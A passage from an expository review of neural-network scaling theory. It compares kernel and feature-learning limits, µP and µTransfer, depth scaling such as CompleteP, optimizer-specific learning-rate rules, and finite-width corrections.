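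Dividing the output by √n = 100 gives the output weights an effective size of 0.0001. With a learning rate of 1, each neuron moves by 1 × 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, and the output moves by 10,000 × 0.0001 × 1 = 1. This division is the main change µP makes to SP. The other change is to enlarge the updates of the first layer, because that layer would otherwise stay fixed in the limit.

Yang and Hu also measured the largest usable learning rate of ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 photographs. As predicted, it fell in proportion to 1/n under SP and stayed constant under µP. Their result implies that feature learning in an SP network fades if one keeps widening the network and lowers the learning rate enough to keep it stable. They stress that this does not contradict the feature learning seen in real SP networks, which have finite width.

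### Either the features change or a kernel describes training

In a stable parametrization, r is either zero or positive. Yang and Hu's dichotomy theorem states that, if the parametrization is also non-trivial, this alone determines which of two mutually exclusive kinds of limit results. The hidden layers change if r is zero, and training reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel if r is positive.

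The theorem rules out two kinds of limit that the definitions alone would allow. In one, the hidden layers stay fixed while the output follows a more complicated rule than a kernel method. In the other, all activations change but the similarities between inputs do not, as if the whole layer had rotated.

If each neuron's movement shrinks to zero as the network widens, the network stays close to its linear approximation, as in the two-layer case, and a kernel describes its training. If the neurons move by about 1, the curvature of the activation function affects training. Tanh, for instance, flattens out at −1 and 1, so doubling the learning rate cannot keep doubling the effect, whereas in a kernel method it would.

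The proof assumes that the network is fully connected, that its activation function is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU, and that the number of training steps does not grow with the width. Without a nonlinearity, the theorem can fail. For example, if we train only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden layer, the network's features change even though a fixed kernel describes its training.

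The theorem uses "feature learning" in the weak sense, and requires only that the last hidden layer change for at least one combination of dataset, learning rate and time. Some parametrizations with r = 0 change only some of the layers. µP is the only stable parametrization in which every layer's update has the largest effect that stability allows.

Practitioners often pretrain a network on one task and reuse its hidden layers for another. The theorem implies that in the kernel limit this is no better than starting from random weights, because pretraining leaves the hidden layers unchanged. Yang and Hu prove that this remains true even if all the weights are trained further on the new task.

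In an infinite-width limit where features change, the network's output is zero before training, and every random initialization leads to the same trained function. Researchers sometimes train several networks and use the differences between their predictions to measure uncertainty, but in this limit the predictions would be identical.

### Tensor programs

The dichotomy theorem says which limits exist. To compute them, Yang and Hu use tensor programs, which Yang had developed in three earlier papers. A tensor program is a list of instructions that produces vectors with n entries and single numbers by means of three operations:

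- multiply a vector by a random matrix W or by its transpose, which is W with rows and columns exchanged
- apply a fixed function to one or more vectors, entry by entry
- average over the entries of a vector to get a single number

A complete training run, including the gradients and weight updates, fits this format. The trained matrix is the initial matrix plus a sum of outer products of earlier vectors, so multiplying by it needs only the operations above.

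The master theorem assigns to every vector in the program a random variable Z that describes a typical entry. As n grows, the average of any well-behaved function of the entries converges to its expected value under the Zs. One can therefore treat the neurons in a layer as independent draws from the same distribution. This distribution of activations plays the same role as ρ in the two-layer theory.

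Fixed rules determine each Z from the earlier ones. Applying a function to vectors means applying it to their Zs, and an average over entries becomes an expected value. Multiplication by W gives a normally distributed Z, as one would expect of a sum of many random terms, but this Z needs a correction if the program has already used the transpose of W.

The correction arises when a vector z is multiplied first by the transpose of W and then by W. Entry i of the result contains zᵢ times the sum of the squares of 10,000 weights. The squares average about 0.0001, so their sum is about 1, and the result is a copy of z plus the random part. This happens throughout training, because the gradient passes backwards through the transpose of W and changes the activations that then pass forwards through W. As a result, the hidden values of a trained network generally do not follow a normal distribution,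 even at infinite width.

The theorem shows how to compute the limit, but the computation soon becomes too large to carry out because the functions nest inside each other at every training step. Even for an activation function as simple as squaring, the calculation after t steps involves polynomials of degree about 2^t, which is over a million at t = 20. Yang and Hu could check the limit of nonlinear networks with two hidden layers for only a few steps on random data, where networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 agreed with it.

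### Word analogies and unfamiliar alphabets

For tests on real data, Yang and Hu chose tasks that depend on good features. One was Word2Vec, which learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. They trained it on two texts from Wikipedia, text8 and the larger fil9, and scored the lists on word analogies, such as "what is to a queen as a man is to a woman?"

| Training text | Width 256 | Width 1,024 | µP limit | Kernel limit |
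|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 | 41.58% | 42.56% | 43.31% | 0.0% |
| fil9 | 54.24% | 55.69% | 56.45% | 0.0% |

The kernel limit scores zero because its word vectors stay random, which makes its answers random choices from a vocabulary of over 70,000 words. In the µP limit, the names of American cities and states formed two separate groups. At width 64 the groups were only partly separate, and in the kernel limit they were completely mixed.

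The other task used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. After pretraining, a network saw one example of each of five new characters and had to recognize further examples. Guessing would score 20 per cent. A network with 8 hidden neurons scored 64.54 per cent, against 41.68 per cent for the kernel limit of the same architecture. As the networks got wider, their scores approached that of the µP limit from below. The µP limit also beat the kernel limits of ReLU networks, although it had no nonlinearity.

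These results are good evidence against the kernel limit as a model of pretraining. But they provide little evidence about depth, because the networks tested had a single hidden layer and no nonlinearity. Yang and Hu chose this architecture because its infinite-width limit is easy to compute. This limit behaves exactly like a finite network with as many hidden neurons as inputs and outputs combined, initialized with a particular non-random matrix. The networks have no matrix between two hidden layers, so the results cover only the case where µP is the same as the mean-field limit.

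The separation of cities and states comes close to a feature in the strong sense, and it clearly appears in the limit. But Yang and Hu found it by training the infinite-width network on Wikipedia and plotting the result, rather than by deriving it from the equations.

### Following similarities instead of neurons

Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), a method from statistical physics, makes the limit of deep nonlinear networks easier to compute. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, used it to derive the same limit as Yang and Hu. Their equations follow two matrices in each layer:

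- The feature kernel Φ compares activations. For input μ at time t and input ν at time s, it multiplies each neuron's two activations and averages over the layer. It is large if the two inputs activate the same neurons.
- The gradient kernel G does the same with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each neuron.

Together, these matrices determine how the output evolves. Multiplying Φ in one layer by G in the next, and summing the products over all layers, gives the neural tangent kernel at that moment. This kernel changes during training, unlike in the kernel limit.

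The matrices and the neurons determine each other, so the equations form a closed system. The input to a neuron has a random part from the initial weights and a learned part. The random part follows a normal distribution whose covariances are the entries of Φ in the layer below. The learned part is a sum of the errors so far, weighted by the same matrix and by the neuron's own gradients. The gradients follow a matching equation that uses G from the layer above. The matrices are therefore enough to generate typical neurons, and averaging over these neurons gives the matrices again. Bordelon and Pehlevan start with a guess and alternate between these two steps until the matrices stop changing. Two further matrices per layer account for the correction that arises because training uses both W and its transpose.

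The parameter γ₀ sets the strength of feature learning. The equations reduce to the kernel limit at γ₀ = 0 and match µP at γ₀ = 1.

They have an exact solution for a linear network with one hidden layer, if the inputs all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. Take two such inputs, both with label 1. Before training, the feature kernel gives a similarity of 0 between the two inputs and 1 between each input and itself. After training with γ₀ = 1, these values are 0.37 and 1.37. If the labels are 1 and −1 instead, the similarity between the two inputs after training is −0.37. With γ₀ = 0, the similarities don't change. So in this case the limit predicts how the features change, which is that they group the inputs by label. Random labels would also produce such a grouping, because the formula works for any labels.

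To test the theory on a nonlinear network, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained a three-hidden-layer tanh network on ten CIFAR-10 images. At width 2,500, the predicted distributions of hidden values and the predicted matrices matched those of the trained network. They then varied the width and found that the predicted and trained matrices became nearly perfectly aligned at a width of around 500. This is much better evidence for a deep limit than the Word2Vec scores, although the test used only ten images.

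They used so few because of the computation required. With P training inputs and T time steps, each matrix has PT rows and PT columns, and the computing time grows as P³T³. Up to a constant factor, ten images and 100 steps require about a billion operations. With 50,000 images and 10,000 steps, the calculation requires about 10²⁶ operations, and each matrix has 2.5 × 10¹⁷ entries. Solving the equations takes less computation than training an actual network only if the network's width is much larger than PT.

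Bordelon and Pehlevan also acknowledge that their derivation relies on heuristic methods from physics and is not entirely rigorous. Like Yang and Hu's proofs, it assumes that the amount of data and the number of steps stay fixed as the width grows.

### Two ways to make a network infinitely deep

So far, the number of layers has stayed fixed while the width grew. Very deep networks usually have residual connections, which means that each block of layers adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, work this way. With L blocks, the update is

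h ← h + L^(−α) · F(h)

where F is what the block computes, and the exponent α controls how much each block contributes.

Suppose L = 100 and each F(h) has size about 1. Before training, the blocks' contributions are random, so 100 of them add up to about 10. An α of ½ multiplies each by 0.1 and reduces the total to 1, while a smaller α would let the total grow with depth. An α of 1 multiplies each by 0.01, so the untrained blocks together add only 0.1. They can still have a large effect after training, because learned contributions can point in the same direction and add up to 100 × 0.01 = 1.

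Both choices have an infinite-depth limit. Simon and colleagues describe the running total as changing smoothly from block to block when α = 1 and spreading out like a particle in random motion when α = ½.

In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that α = ½ brings back a form of lazy training. Consider a block that multiplies its input by two weights. For 100 blocks to change the total by about 1, each must contribute 0.01. With α = ½, the block's output is multiplied by 0.1, so each weight needs to change by about 0.1. Each change on its own then contributes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the product of the two changes adds only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, one tenth as much. With 10,000 blocks, it would add one hundredth as much. Each block therefore gets closer to its linear approximation as the network gets deeper, even though the total still changes by about 1. With α = 1, each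 weight changes by about 1, and the product of the changes contributes as much as each change on its own at any depth.

The scaling with α = 1 is called CompleteP because it is the only one in this family in which no layer becomes lazy with respect to any of the weights before it. Earlier researchers had favoured α = ½ and argued that no α would let a learning rate tuned on a shallow network work on a deep one.

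Dey and colleagues tested this on transformers with 2 to 128 layers. The best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed the same across depths only with α = 1, and shifted under SP, µP and α = ½. The team then trained language models of up to 1.9 billion parameters, each on 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The table shows the loss on new text for the largest models, and how much computation each scaling saved compared with µP.

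| Shape of the network | Loss with µP | Loss with α = ½ | Loss with CompleteP | Saved with α = ½ | Saved with CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 | −23.7% | 34.4% |

µP says nothing about depth, so it is no surprise that it does worse in the deeper network. The poor result for α = ½ is more informative, as this scaling was designed for deep networks. On a set of language tasks, the average score of the 179-layer model was 54.3 per cent with CompleteP, 52.0 with µP and 50.1 with α = ½.

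Simon and colleagues conclude from this work that transformers in the two depth limits converge to qualitatively different solutions. The trained networks differ in their losses and scores, but Dey and colleagues did not examine which features the networks had learned. They offer the predicted laziness as one possible explanation for why α = 1 works better, but they checked it numerically only in a toy model of width 1. Simon and colleagues think it is not yet clear which limit is more important to study.

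### Attention heads and other directions of growth

A transformer can also grow in other ways. Its attention layers, which let each position in a text draw on other positions, consist of parallel units called heads. One can increase the number of heads, the size of each head or the length of the text. Some models divide a layer into "experts" and use only a few at a time, so the number and size of the experts can grow too. Each of these kinds of growth may have its own limit.

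The size of a head raises the same problem as the matrix W. A head computes how much one position attends to another by multiplying the entries of two vectors, the query and the key, and adding up the products. At the start the two vectors are unrelated and most of the sum cancels, but training makes them correlated. Dey and colleagues therefore divide the sum by the head size rather than its square root. They kept the head size at 64 in all their models, so their wider networks had more heads, with 13 at width 832 and 31 at width 1,984.

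When several quantities go to infinity, the result can depend on the order in which they do so or on their ratio. Simon and colleagues consider the ratio of data to parameters especially important. An infinitely wide network with a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, and its equations do not show how the loss falls as models get larger. Developers increase data and parameters together, but most of the limits described so far, including the theory behind CompleteP, hold the amount of training fixed.

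### The Discretization Hypothesis and what would refute it

The existence of a deep limit does not guarantee that real networks are close to it. The Discretization Hypothesis is the claim that they are. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists believe it and that much important work implicitly relies on it, although it has no precise formulation or proof. They compare real networks to the grid on which a computer solves a continuous equation, with width and depth in place of space and time. The learning rate, batch size and dataset size might be understood in the same way.

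A finer grid gives a more accurate solution but takes more computation. By analogy, Simon and colleagues take the hypothesis to mean that finite size typically makes a network perform worse, and that its only advantage is to save data, time, memory and computation. They would consider the hypothesis falsified if someone showed that finite size brings a general benefit that cannot be achieved in any other way.

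The Word2Vec scores fit the hypothesis, since wider networks did better and the infinite one did best. But when Atanasov and colleagues widened a convolutional network from width 64 on CIFAR-10 according to the kernel scaling, the test loss got worse. The smaller network plausibly did better because its hidden layers still changed during training. The hidden layers of a wide network can also change if it uses µP, so the result counts against the kernel limit but not against the hypothesis.

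This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can always look for a different limit that provides the same benefit. The proposed test also compares performance rather than features, so a finite network that performed slightly worse than its limit but relied on different properties of the input would pass.

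## The case that the limits set the size of updates and not their content

Most people use µP to choose a learning rate rather than to understand features. Before training a large language model, a team needs to know how much each layer can change in one step, and it can work this out by counting the terms in a few sums. Karkada's derivation suggests that µP provides only this rule about sizes, which is sound and works equally well whichever features the network learns.

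### Counting the terms in each layer

People usually train language models with Adam, or its variant AdamW, rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. Every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η at each step, whatever its gradient's size, which makes the counting easier.

A language model has three main kinds of weights. The embedding is a table with one row of n numbers for each token, and the network looks up the row when it reads the token. The hidden matrices turn n activations into n new ones. The output layer turns the last n activations into a score for each possible next token.

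Each neuron in a hidden layer of width n sums n products of a weight and an input. If every weight moves by η and the effects on the current input all have the same sign, the sum changes by about n·η. The learning rate therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/n to keep this change the same at every width. An embedding lookup reads out one row of weights without summing over the width, so each number it outputs changes by only η, and its learning rate doesn't need to change with width.

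The output layer also sums n products, so it needs the same reduction. Its initial weights must also be smaller, because changes in the last hidden layer align with them. The n aligned products sum to √n if the weights start at size 1/√n, as in SP, but to 1 if they start at size 1/n.

| Layer | Initial weights, SP | Initial weights, µP | Learning rate, SP | Learning rate, µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
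| Embedding | 1 | 1 | η | η |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/√n | η | η/n |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | η | η/n |

The table leaves out constant factors, which users can choose so that SP and µP agree at the width they tuned. Suppose we tune a network with n = 256, find that a learning rate of 0.01 works best, and want to train a network with n = 4,096, which is 16 times as wide. Under µP, the learning rate of the hidden matrices and the output layer falls to 0.01/16 = 0.000625, while the embedding's learning rate stays at 0.01. The standard deviation of the initial output weights falls 16-fold, from 0.0625 to about 0.0039. Under SP it falls only 4-fold, to about 0.0156.

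At width 256, one step can change a hidden value by up to 256 × 0.01 = 2.56 if the activations have size 1. At width 4,096, the µP rate gives 4,096 × 0.000625, again 2.56, whereas a rate of 0.01 would give 41. An SP user could prevent this by lowering the single learning rate to 0.000625, but the embedding would then learn 16 times more slowly than it needs to.

These figures are upper bounds, because they assume that all the changes align with the activations. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) points out that the alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

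*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026), a paper on bilingual language models, uses a recipe much like this example. The researchers tuned a model with width 512 and 150 million parameters and chose a learning rate of 0.01. For their largest model, with width 2,048 and 1.43 billion parameters, the rule divides the hidden learning rate by 4, to 0.0025.

### The same rule from the lengths of vectors

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives µP from elementary linear algebra. By Pythagoras' theorem, a vector of n activations of size 1 has length √n. A layer with m inputs and n outputs must therefore turn a vector of length √m into one of length √n, which means stretching it by a factor of √(n/m). The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The spectral condition requires the weight matrix and each update to it to have a spectral norm of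 about √(n/m).

The table follows from this condition. For a hidden matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the required factor is 1. Random weights of size 1/64 give a norm of about 2, which satisfies the condition because it ignores constant factors. An Adam update that moves every weight by η, with all the changes aligned, has a norm of 4,096η, so η must be proportional to 1/n, where n is the width.

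An output layer that produces a single score has 4,096 inputs and one output, and the required factor is 1/64. A row of 4,096 weights of size 1/64 has a norm of 1, which is 64 times too large, while weights of size 1/4,096 give a norm of 1/64. An embedding's input selects one row and counts as a vector of length 1. The embedding has to turn it into a vector of length 64, and a row of 4,096 numbers of size 1 has that length.

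This derivation compares networks of different finite widths and never sends n to infinity. It requires the matrices to stretch the actual activations about as much as they could stretch any vector. Yang and colleagues show that a gradient step on one example meets this condition exactly, because the update stretches that example's activations more than any other direction. For larger batches, they rely on an assumption and a measurement. In networks with hidden layers of 300 neurons, updates from large batches of CIFAR-10 images still acted mainly along fewer than ten directions and lined up well with the activations.

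They also prove that the condition is the largest scaling that works, since training blows up with width if any norm exceeds it. For Adam, though, their argument relies on a result from tensor programs about the form of gradients in wide networks. The infinite-width theory is therefore still partly needed, even if people can apply the rule without solving a limit.

Yang and colleagues use "feature learning" in the weak sense and suggest "nontrivial feature evolution" as another name for it. They argue that any reasonable definition requires the activations to change. This makes the spectral condition necessary, but not sufficient, for learning a recognizable feature.

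### Tuning a small network for a large one

If each layer's updates have the same effect at every width, one may hope that the best learning rate is also the same. Yang, Hu and colleagues built a procedure on this idea in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) and called it µTransfer:

1. Set up the large network according to µP.
2. Tune a smaller version of it.
3. Copy the settings to the large network.

Mistakes in the first step are easy to make, but a coordinate check can reveal them. To run the check, researchers train networks of several widths for a few steps and plot how much their activations change. These changes should be level across widths. When the team did this with a transformer over four steps of Adam, the output scores and attention scores changed more in wider SP networks, while the word embeddings changed by the same amount at any width. Under µP, the changes in all three were level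 across widths.

This imbalance explains why µTransfer can improve performance as well as save tuning. In a wide SP network, the learning rate must be low enough to keep the output scores from growing too large, and at that rate the embeddings barely learn. *Tensor Programs V* found that a transformer of width 8,192 did worse under SP than under µP, even with a directly tuned SP learning rate.

Settings that govern optimization transfer, such as the learning rate and its schedule, Adam's averaging constants, the scale of the initial weights and the multipliers in each layer. Settings that prevent overfitting do not, because the right amount of regularization also depends on the quantity of data. The theory covers transfer between widths. In experiments with transformers, settings also carried over between depths, batch sizes, text lengths and training times, although the best scale for the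 initial weights did not transfer well between depths. The small network must not be too small, and the team suggests a width of at least 256 and at least 5,000 training steps.

One of the two best-known results is for BERT-large, an early language model with 350 million parameters. The team tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, which used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. When they copied the settings to BERT-large with µP, the test loss was 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings, and accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.3 to 87.0 per cent. Training diverged when they copied the settings without µP.

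The other was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The small model had a width of 256, so the increase in width is the same as in the worked example. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the final training run. The table compares the result with a new run with the original settings, and with the published scores of two GPT-3 models. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most plausible continuation. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained several worked examples.

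| | 6.7B, µTransfer | 6.7B, new run | 6.7B, published | 13B, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 1.98 | 2.03 | – | – |
| LAMBADA, no examples | 73.5% | 70.8% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| HellaSwag, no examples | 72.0% | 66.7% | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| LAMBADA, few-shot | 74.7% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 81.3% |

Overall, the model tuned with µTransfer was comparable to the published model of twice its size, but either of two other differences could have contributed to the gain. The tuned model mistakenly used a different way of encoding word positions, and it ran at higher numerical precision because it had kept diverging.

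Lingle's *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) tested the method on larger models and found that plain µP does not reliably give transfer in modern language-model training. *u-μP* (2024) confirmed this. The original demonstrations had made transfer look better than it was by repeating a small dataset many times with a constant learning rate. In a standard setup, the best settings drifted with width. Removing the trainable weights from the normalization layers was one of two changes that stopped the drift.

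The other concerned weight decay. AdamW shrinks each weight at every step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, so dividing the hidden learning rate by 16 also divides the shrinkage by 16. The repair keeps the shrinkage independent of the learning rate. *Mix, Don't Tune* uses a decay setting of 0.4 instead of 0.1 for its largest model, which cancels the effect of the fourfold cut in the learning rate. These repairs are still corrections to sizes, but they show that the table above is incomplete for some training setups. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several studies in which µTransfer helped mainly in the early stages of training.

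### Optimizers that need a different count

Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, which leads to the factor of 1/n. Other optimizers turn gradients into weight changes differently. In *Extending μP*, Gupta, Ngom and colleagues (2026) used the spectral condition to derive the right learning rates for six of them. For each, they estimated the spectral norm of a typical update and chose the power of the width that brings that norm to the required value. The results for hidden layers of equal width are as follows.

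| Optimizer | Hidden learning rate | Output learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, ADOPT, Sophia | falls as 1/n | falls as 1/n |
| Shampoo | constant | falls as 1/√n |
| LAMB | constant | constant |
| Muon | constant | not applicable |

LAMB needs no correction because it scales each layer's update to the size of that layer's weights. Muon, which has become popular for language models, replaces each hidden matrix's update with one that stretches all directions equally. This fixes the update's spectral norm, so the hidden learning rate stays the same from width 256 to 4,096. Gupta and colleagues trained small language models at several widths with these rules and found that the best learning rate, which was 0.1 for Sophia, did not change with width.

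Muon handles only hidden matrices, so developers use AdamW for the other parameters. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) found that the best base learning rate for this combination stayed roughly constant across widths and depths if the residual blocks followed CompleteP's scaling. *Byte Language Models* (2026) used µP-style transfer with the same pair of optimizers for models of 200 million to 3 billion parameters. Researchers have since applied the method to optimizers that limit the size of the weights as well as the updates, as in *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026).

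µP keeps the norms equal across widths at any given step, but *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) notes that µP does not guarantee the right norms throughout a training run.

The idea has also carried over to networks trained without backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients. In predictive coding, a brain-inspired method, the neurons' activities settle before any weights change. In *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) adapted µP to predictive coding and trained networks of more than 100 layers on simple classification tasks, which had not been possible with this method before.

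### Experts and hybrid networks

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of the experts in each layer at a time. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025) still described extending µP to such models as an open challenge. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) derived a scaling for these models from DMFT.

Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* that µP behaves as usual if the number of experts stays fixed. But when that number grows with the width, the best learning rate no longer transfers reliably and larger networks sometimes do worse, even though µP still satisfies all of its formal requirements.

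The cause is another random sum. Suppose the layer averages the outputs of 64 active experts. Their initial weights are random, so outputs of size 1 mostly cancel, and the average has size 1/8. The average shrinks further with more experts, which makes parts of the later updates depend on the network's size as well. In the team's experiments, some of these parts still vanished as the network grew, even after 1,000 steps.

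The fix depends on how the network grows. If the experts stay small, their output weights should start larger by a factor of the square root of the number of experts. If the experts grow too, they should all start with the same weights so that their outputs cannot cancel. With these changes, the learning rate transferred again in tests that included transformers with up to 2.5 billion parameters.

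Hybrid models pose a different problem. They combine transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which process a text by updating a running summary of it. Some operations in state-space blocks fall outside the conditions under which tensor programs can compute a limit, and theorists had derived special scaling rules for them. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared these rules with plain µP in seven architectures at widths of 256, 512 and 1,024. Under plain µP, the best learning rate was the same at every width in all seven. Under the full set of special rules, the best learning rate shifted with width in all six architectures that contained state-space blocks, and under SP it shifted in all seven.

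This looks like support for the view that µP works without the limit. Seo and colleagues explain the result by sizes alone, saying that µP keeps the ratio of updates to weights constant and Adam evens out the differences between components. But every scaling they tried failed the coordinate check, so the size of the activations still changed with width even where the learning rate transferred. A simple explanation based on sizes also has trouble accounting for that. The special rules also assume a different version of the state-space block and a summary that grows without bound, so their failure at these widths does not show that the theory behind them is wrong.

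### What developers report

Several developers have described using µP in their own models. An early case was *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), whose developers ran 200 random combinations of settings on a model with 40 million parameters and used the best one for models of 111 million to 2.7 billion. The largest model in these reports is Cohere's *Command A* (2025), with 111 billion parameters. Cohere says it tuned smaller models and transferred the settings with µTransfer, but repeated the search for each model size because each search assumes a fixed number of layers. Cohere therefore transferred settings between widths but not between depths.

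Practice is more mixed for hybrid models. The developers of Falcon-H1, a family with up to 34 billion parameters, tuned 35 separate multipliers. *Learnable Multipliers* (2026) calls these µP multipliers and uses them as a strong baseline. According to Seo and colleagues, however, the multipliers were meant to stabilize training and improve performance, not to transfer settings from a small model to a large one. Seo and colleagues add that most production hybrids, including Nvidia's Nemotron-H, are still tuned separately at each size, although plain µP transferred without loss when they tried it on a Nemotron-H architecture.

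These reports show that µP is useful to developers who spend a lot of money on training. They contain little evidence about features, because the developers had no reason to compare what their small and large models had learned.

### One rule for every dataset

The µP formulas depend on the width, the type of layer and the optimizer, but not on the data. The hidden learning rate would be divided by 16 both for a network trained on French poetry and for one trained on chess games, although the two would learn very different things. The rule alone therefore does not determine which features a network learns.

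The maximal update parametrization works on different kinds of problems, which supports this view. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the probabilities of particle collisions, using the same table of scaling rules for Adam as for language models. In a test with short training runs, the best learning rate was about 0.001 regardless of network size. The method failed for a special transformer that first moves each particle into its own frame of reference, and the team suspects that the parts specific to this architecture are the cause.

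Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks*, derived a learning-rate rule using only a limit on the average size of the updates at initialization. Under their rule, the learning rate should scale as depth to the power −3/2, so a network four times as deep needs one-eighth the learning rate. The exponent is the same for convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, and experiments on several datasets agreed with it.

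Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, trained world models, which predict how a scene will change after an action. They used µP to compare networks of different widths, and varied a term in the loss that controls how activations are distributed. Almost every activation was non-zero with one version of this term, while many were exactly zero with another. In the second case, in a simple environment divided into zones, the pattern of active neurons indicated which zone the agent was in. The loss determined which kind of representation emerged, and µP was compatible with both.

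The choice of optimizer may matter in a similar way. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) compares GPT-2 models trained with each optimizer on text with added typing errors and after further training on instructions. Both optimizers can satisfy the spectral condition, so if they learn different features, the size of the updates alone does not determine which features a network learns. However, these tests measure only how well the features work and do not identify them.

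These arguments make a strong case that the scaling rule sets only the size of updates, but a limit includes more than its scaling. The mean-field equation contains the error on every training example, and the DMFT equations contain the inputs and labels. In the example that Bordelon and Pehlevan solved exactly, the scaling was the same whatever the labels, yet the limit grouped the inputs by label. So a limit can depend on the data even though µP doesn't. Because µP doesn't depend on the data, its success as a scaling rule is no evidence that anyone can predict features.

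### Can the rule be evidence for the limit?

Those who take the limit more seriously can reply that µP came out of the study of infinite networks, and that a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. *Tensor Programs V* explains transfer by the infinite-width limit, using an analogy from probability theory.

Suppose we flip n coins, count heads as +1 and tails as −1, and multiply the total by a factor c, chosen to minimize some penalty on the result. The total is typically about √n in size, so the best c shrinks as we add coins. If we write c = α/√n, the scaled total approaches a bell curve whose spread depends only on α. The penalty then approaches a fixed function of α, so the best α settles too, and we could find it with 1,000 coins and reuse it for a million. The coins stand for the random initial weights, α for the learning rate under µP, and the penalty for the loss after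 training. The best learning rate transfers across widths because the loss has an infinite-width limit.

Under this explanation, if the loss converges to a limit with a single best learning rate, the best learning rate must settle as the network gets wider. Counting does not imply this, because it gives only orders of magnitude. The spectral condition would still be satisfied if the best learning rate kept moving between 0.005 and 0.02. The kind of limit also matters under this explanation. SP with a learning rate proportional to 1/n has an infinite-width limit too, but *Tensor Programs V* argues that its settings do not transfer, because that limit is the kernel one.

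Results on mixtures of experts weaken the reply. Vankadara and colleagues share the reply's premise that finite networks should approximate an infinite one, and they derived a limit for µP in each of their cases. Transfer still failed in some of those cases, so having a limit in which features change does not guarantee transfer at practical sizes.

Yang, Hu and colleagues raised another difficulty themselves. µTransfer is useful only if the large network ends up better than the small one, so the two must compute different functions. The best learning rate must therefore settle at a width where the function is still changing. They call the best learning rate a "macroscopic" quantity and the function a "microscopic" one, and describe the gap between them as a theoretical puzzle. Successfully reusing a learning rate from width 256 at width 4,096 shows that the best learning rate had nearly settled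 at 256, but it doesn't show whether the features had.

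## The case that features are decided at finite size

Even if the best learning rate has settled by width 256, the features may still depend on width. Some researchers think real networks learn features because they are finite. Part of their case applies only to the kernel limit, but the arguments about the amount of data and the shortage of neurons also apply to the mean-field limit and µP.

### Corrections in depth divided by width

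Feature learning is a finite-width correction according to Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, a book based on research with Boris Hanin. Write θ for a network's initial weights and θ* for its trained ones. If we treat the weights as a single number for simplicity, the trained network's output is

f(θ*) = f(θ) + (θ* − θ) · f′(θ) + ½(θ* − θ)² · f″(θ) + …

In general, all of the infinitely many terms matter, but under standard scaling the terms from f″ onwards vanish as n grows, which gives the kernel limit. Roberts and Yaida consider this limit a poor model of deep networks and equate it with a network that has no hidden layers.

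They therefore keep the next term of an expansion in 1/n. Let p(f*) be the probability distribution of the trained function over random initial weights. Then

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + terms of order 1/n²

Here p₀ is the distribution in the kernel limit, and it is Gaussian. The leading correction, p₁/n, also depends on the second and third derivatives of f. With this correction, the hidden layers change during training, and the result depends on the learning algorithm, as it does in practice.

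The two-layer network with 10,000 neurons shows where the 1/n comes from. With an output factor of 1/√n, one step moves each neuron by 0.01. The direction of each shift depends on the random sign of the neuron's outgoing weight, so the shifts mostly cancel when we average over the layer to compare two inputs. The similarity therefore changes by only about 0.0001, or 1/n.

In a deeper network these deviations accumulate across layers, so the size of the correction depends on r = L/n, where L is the number of layers. If r is practically zero, the kernel limit is accurate. If r is small but not zero, the first correction is enough to describe the network, and the network learns features. If r is much larger than 1, networks behave chaotically and differ so much from one initialization to the next that the theory breaks down. A network with 20 layers of 1,000 neurons has r = 0.02, which suggests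 a first correction of a few per cent and a second of a few hundredths of a per cent. Roberts and Yaida think that most networks in practical use are in this middle range, and that residual connections extend this range to deeper networks.

The same ratio appears in earlier work by Hanin and Nica, *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019). They prove that the kernel of an untrained ReLU network varies between random initializations by an amount exponential in L/n. If depth and width grow to infinity together, the kernel stays random.

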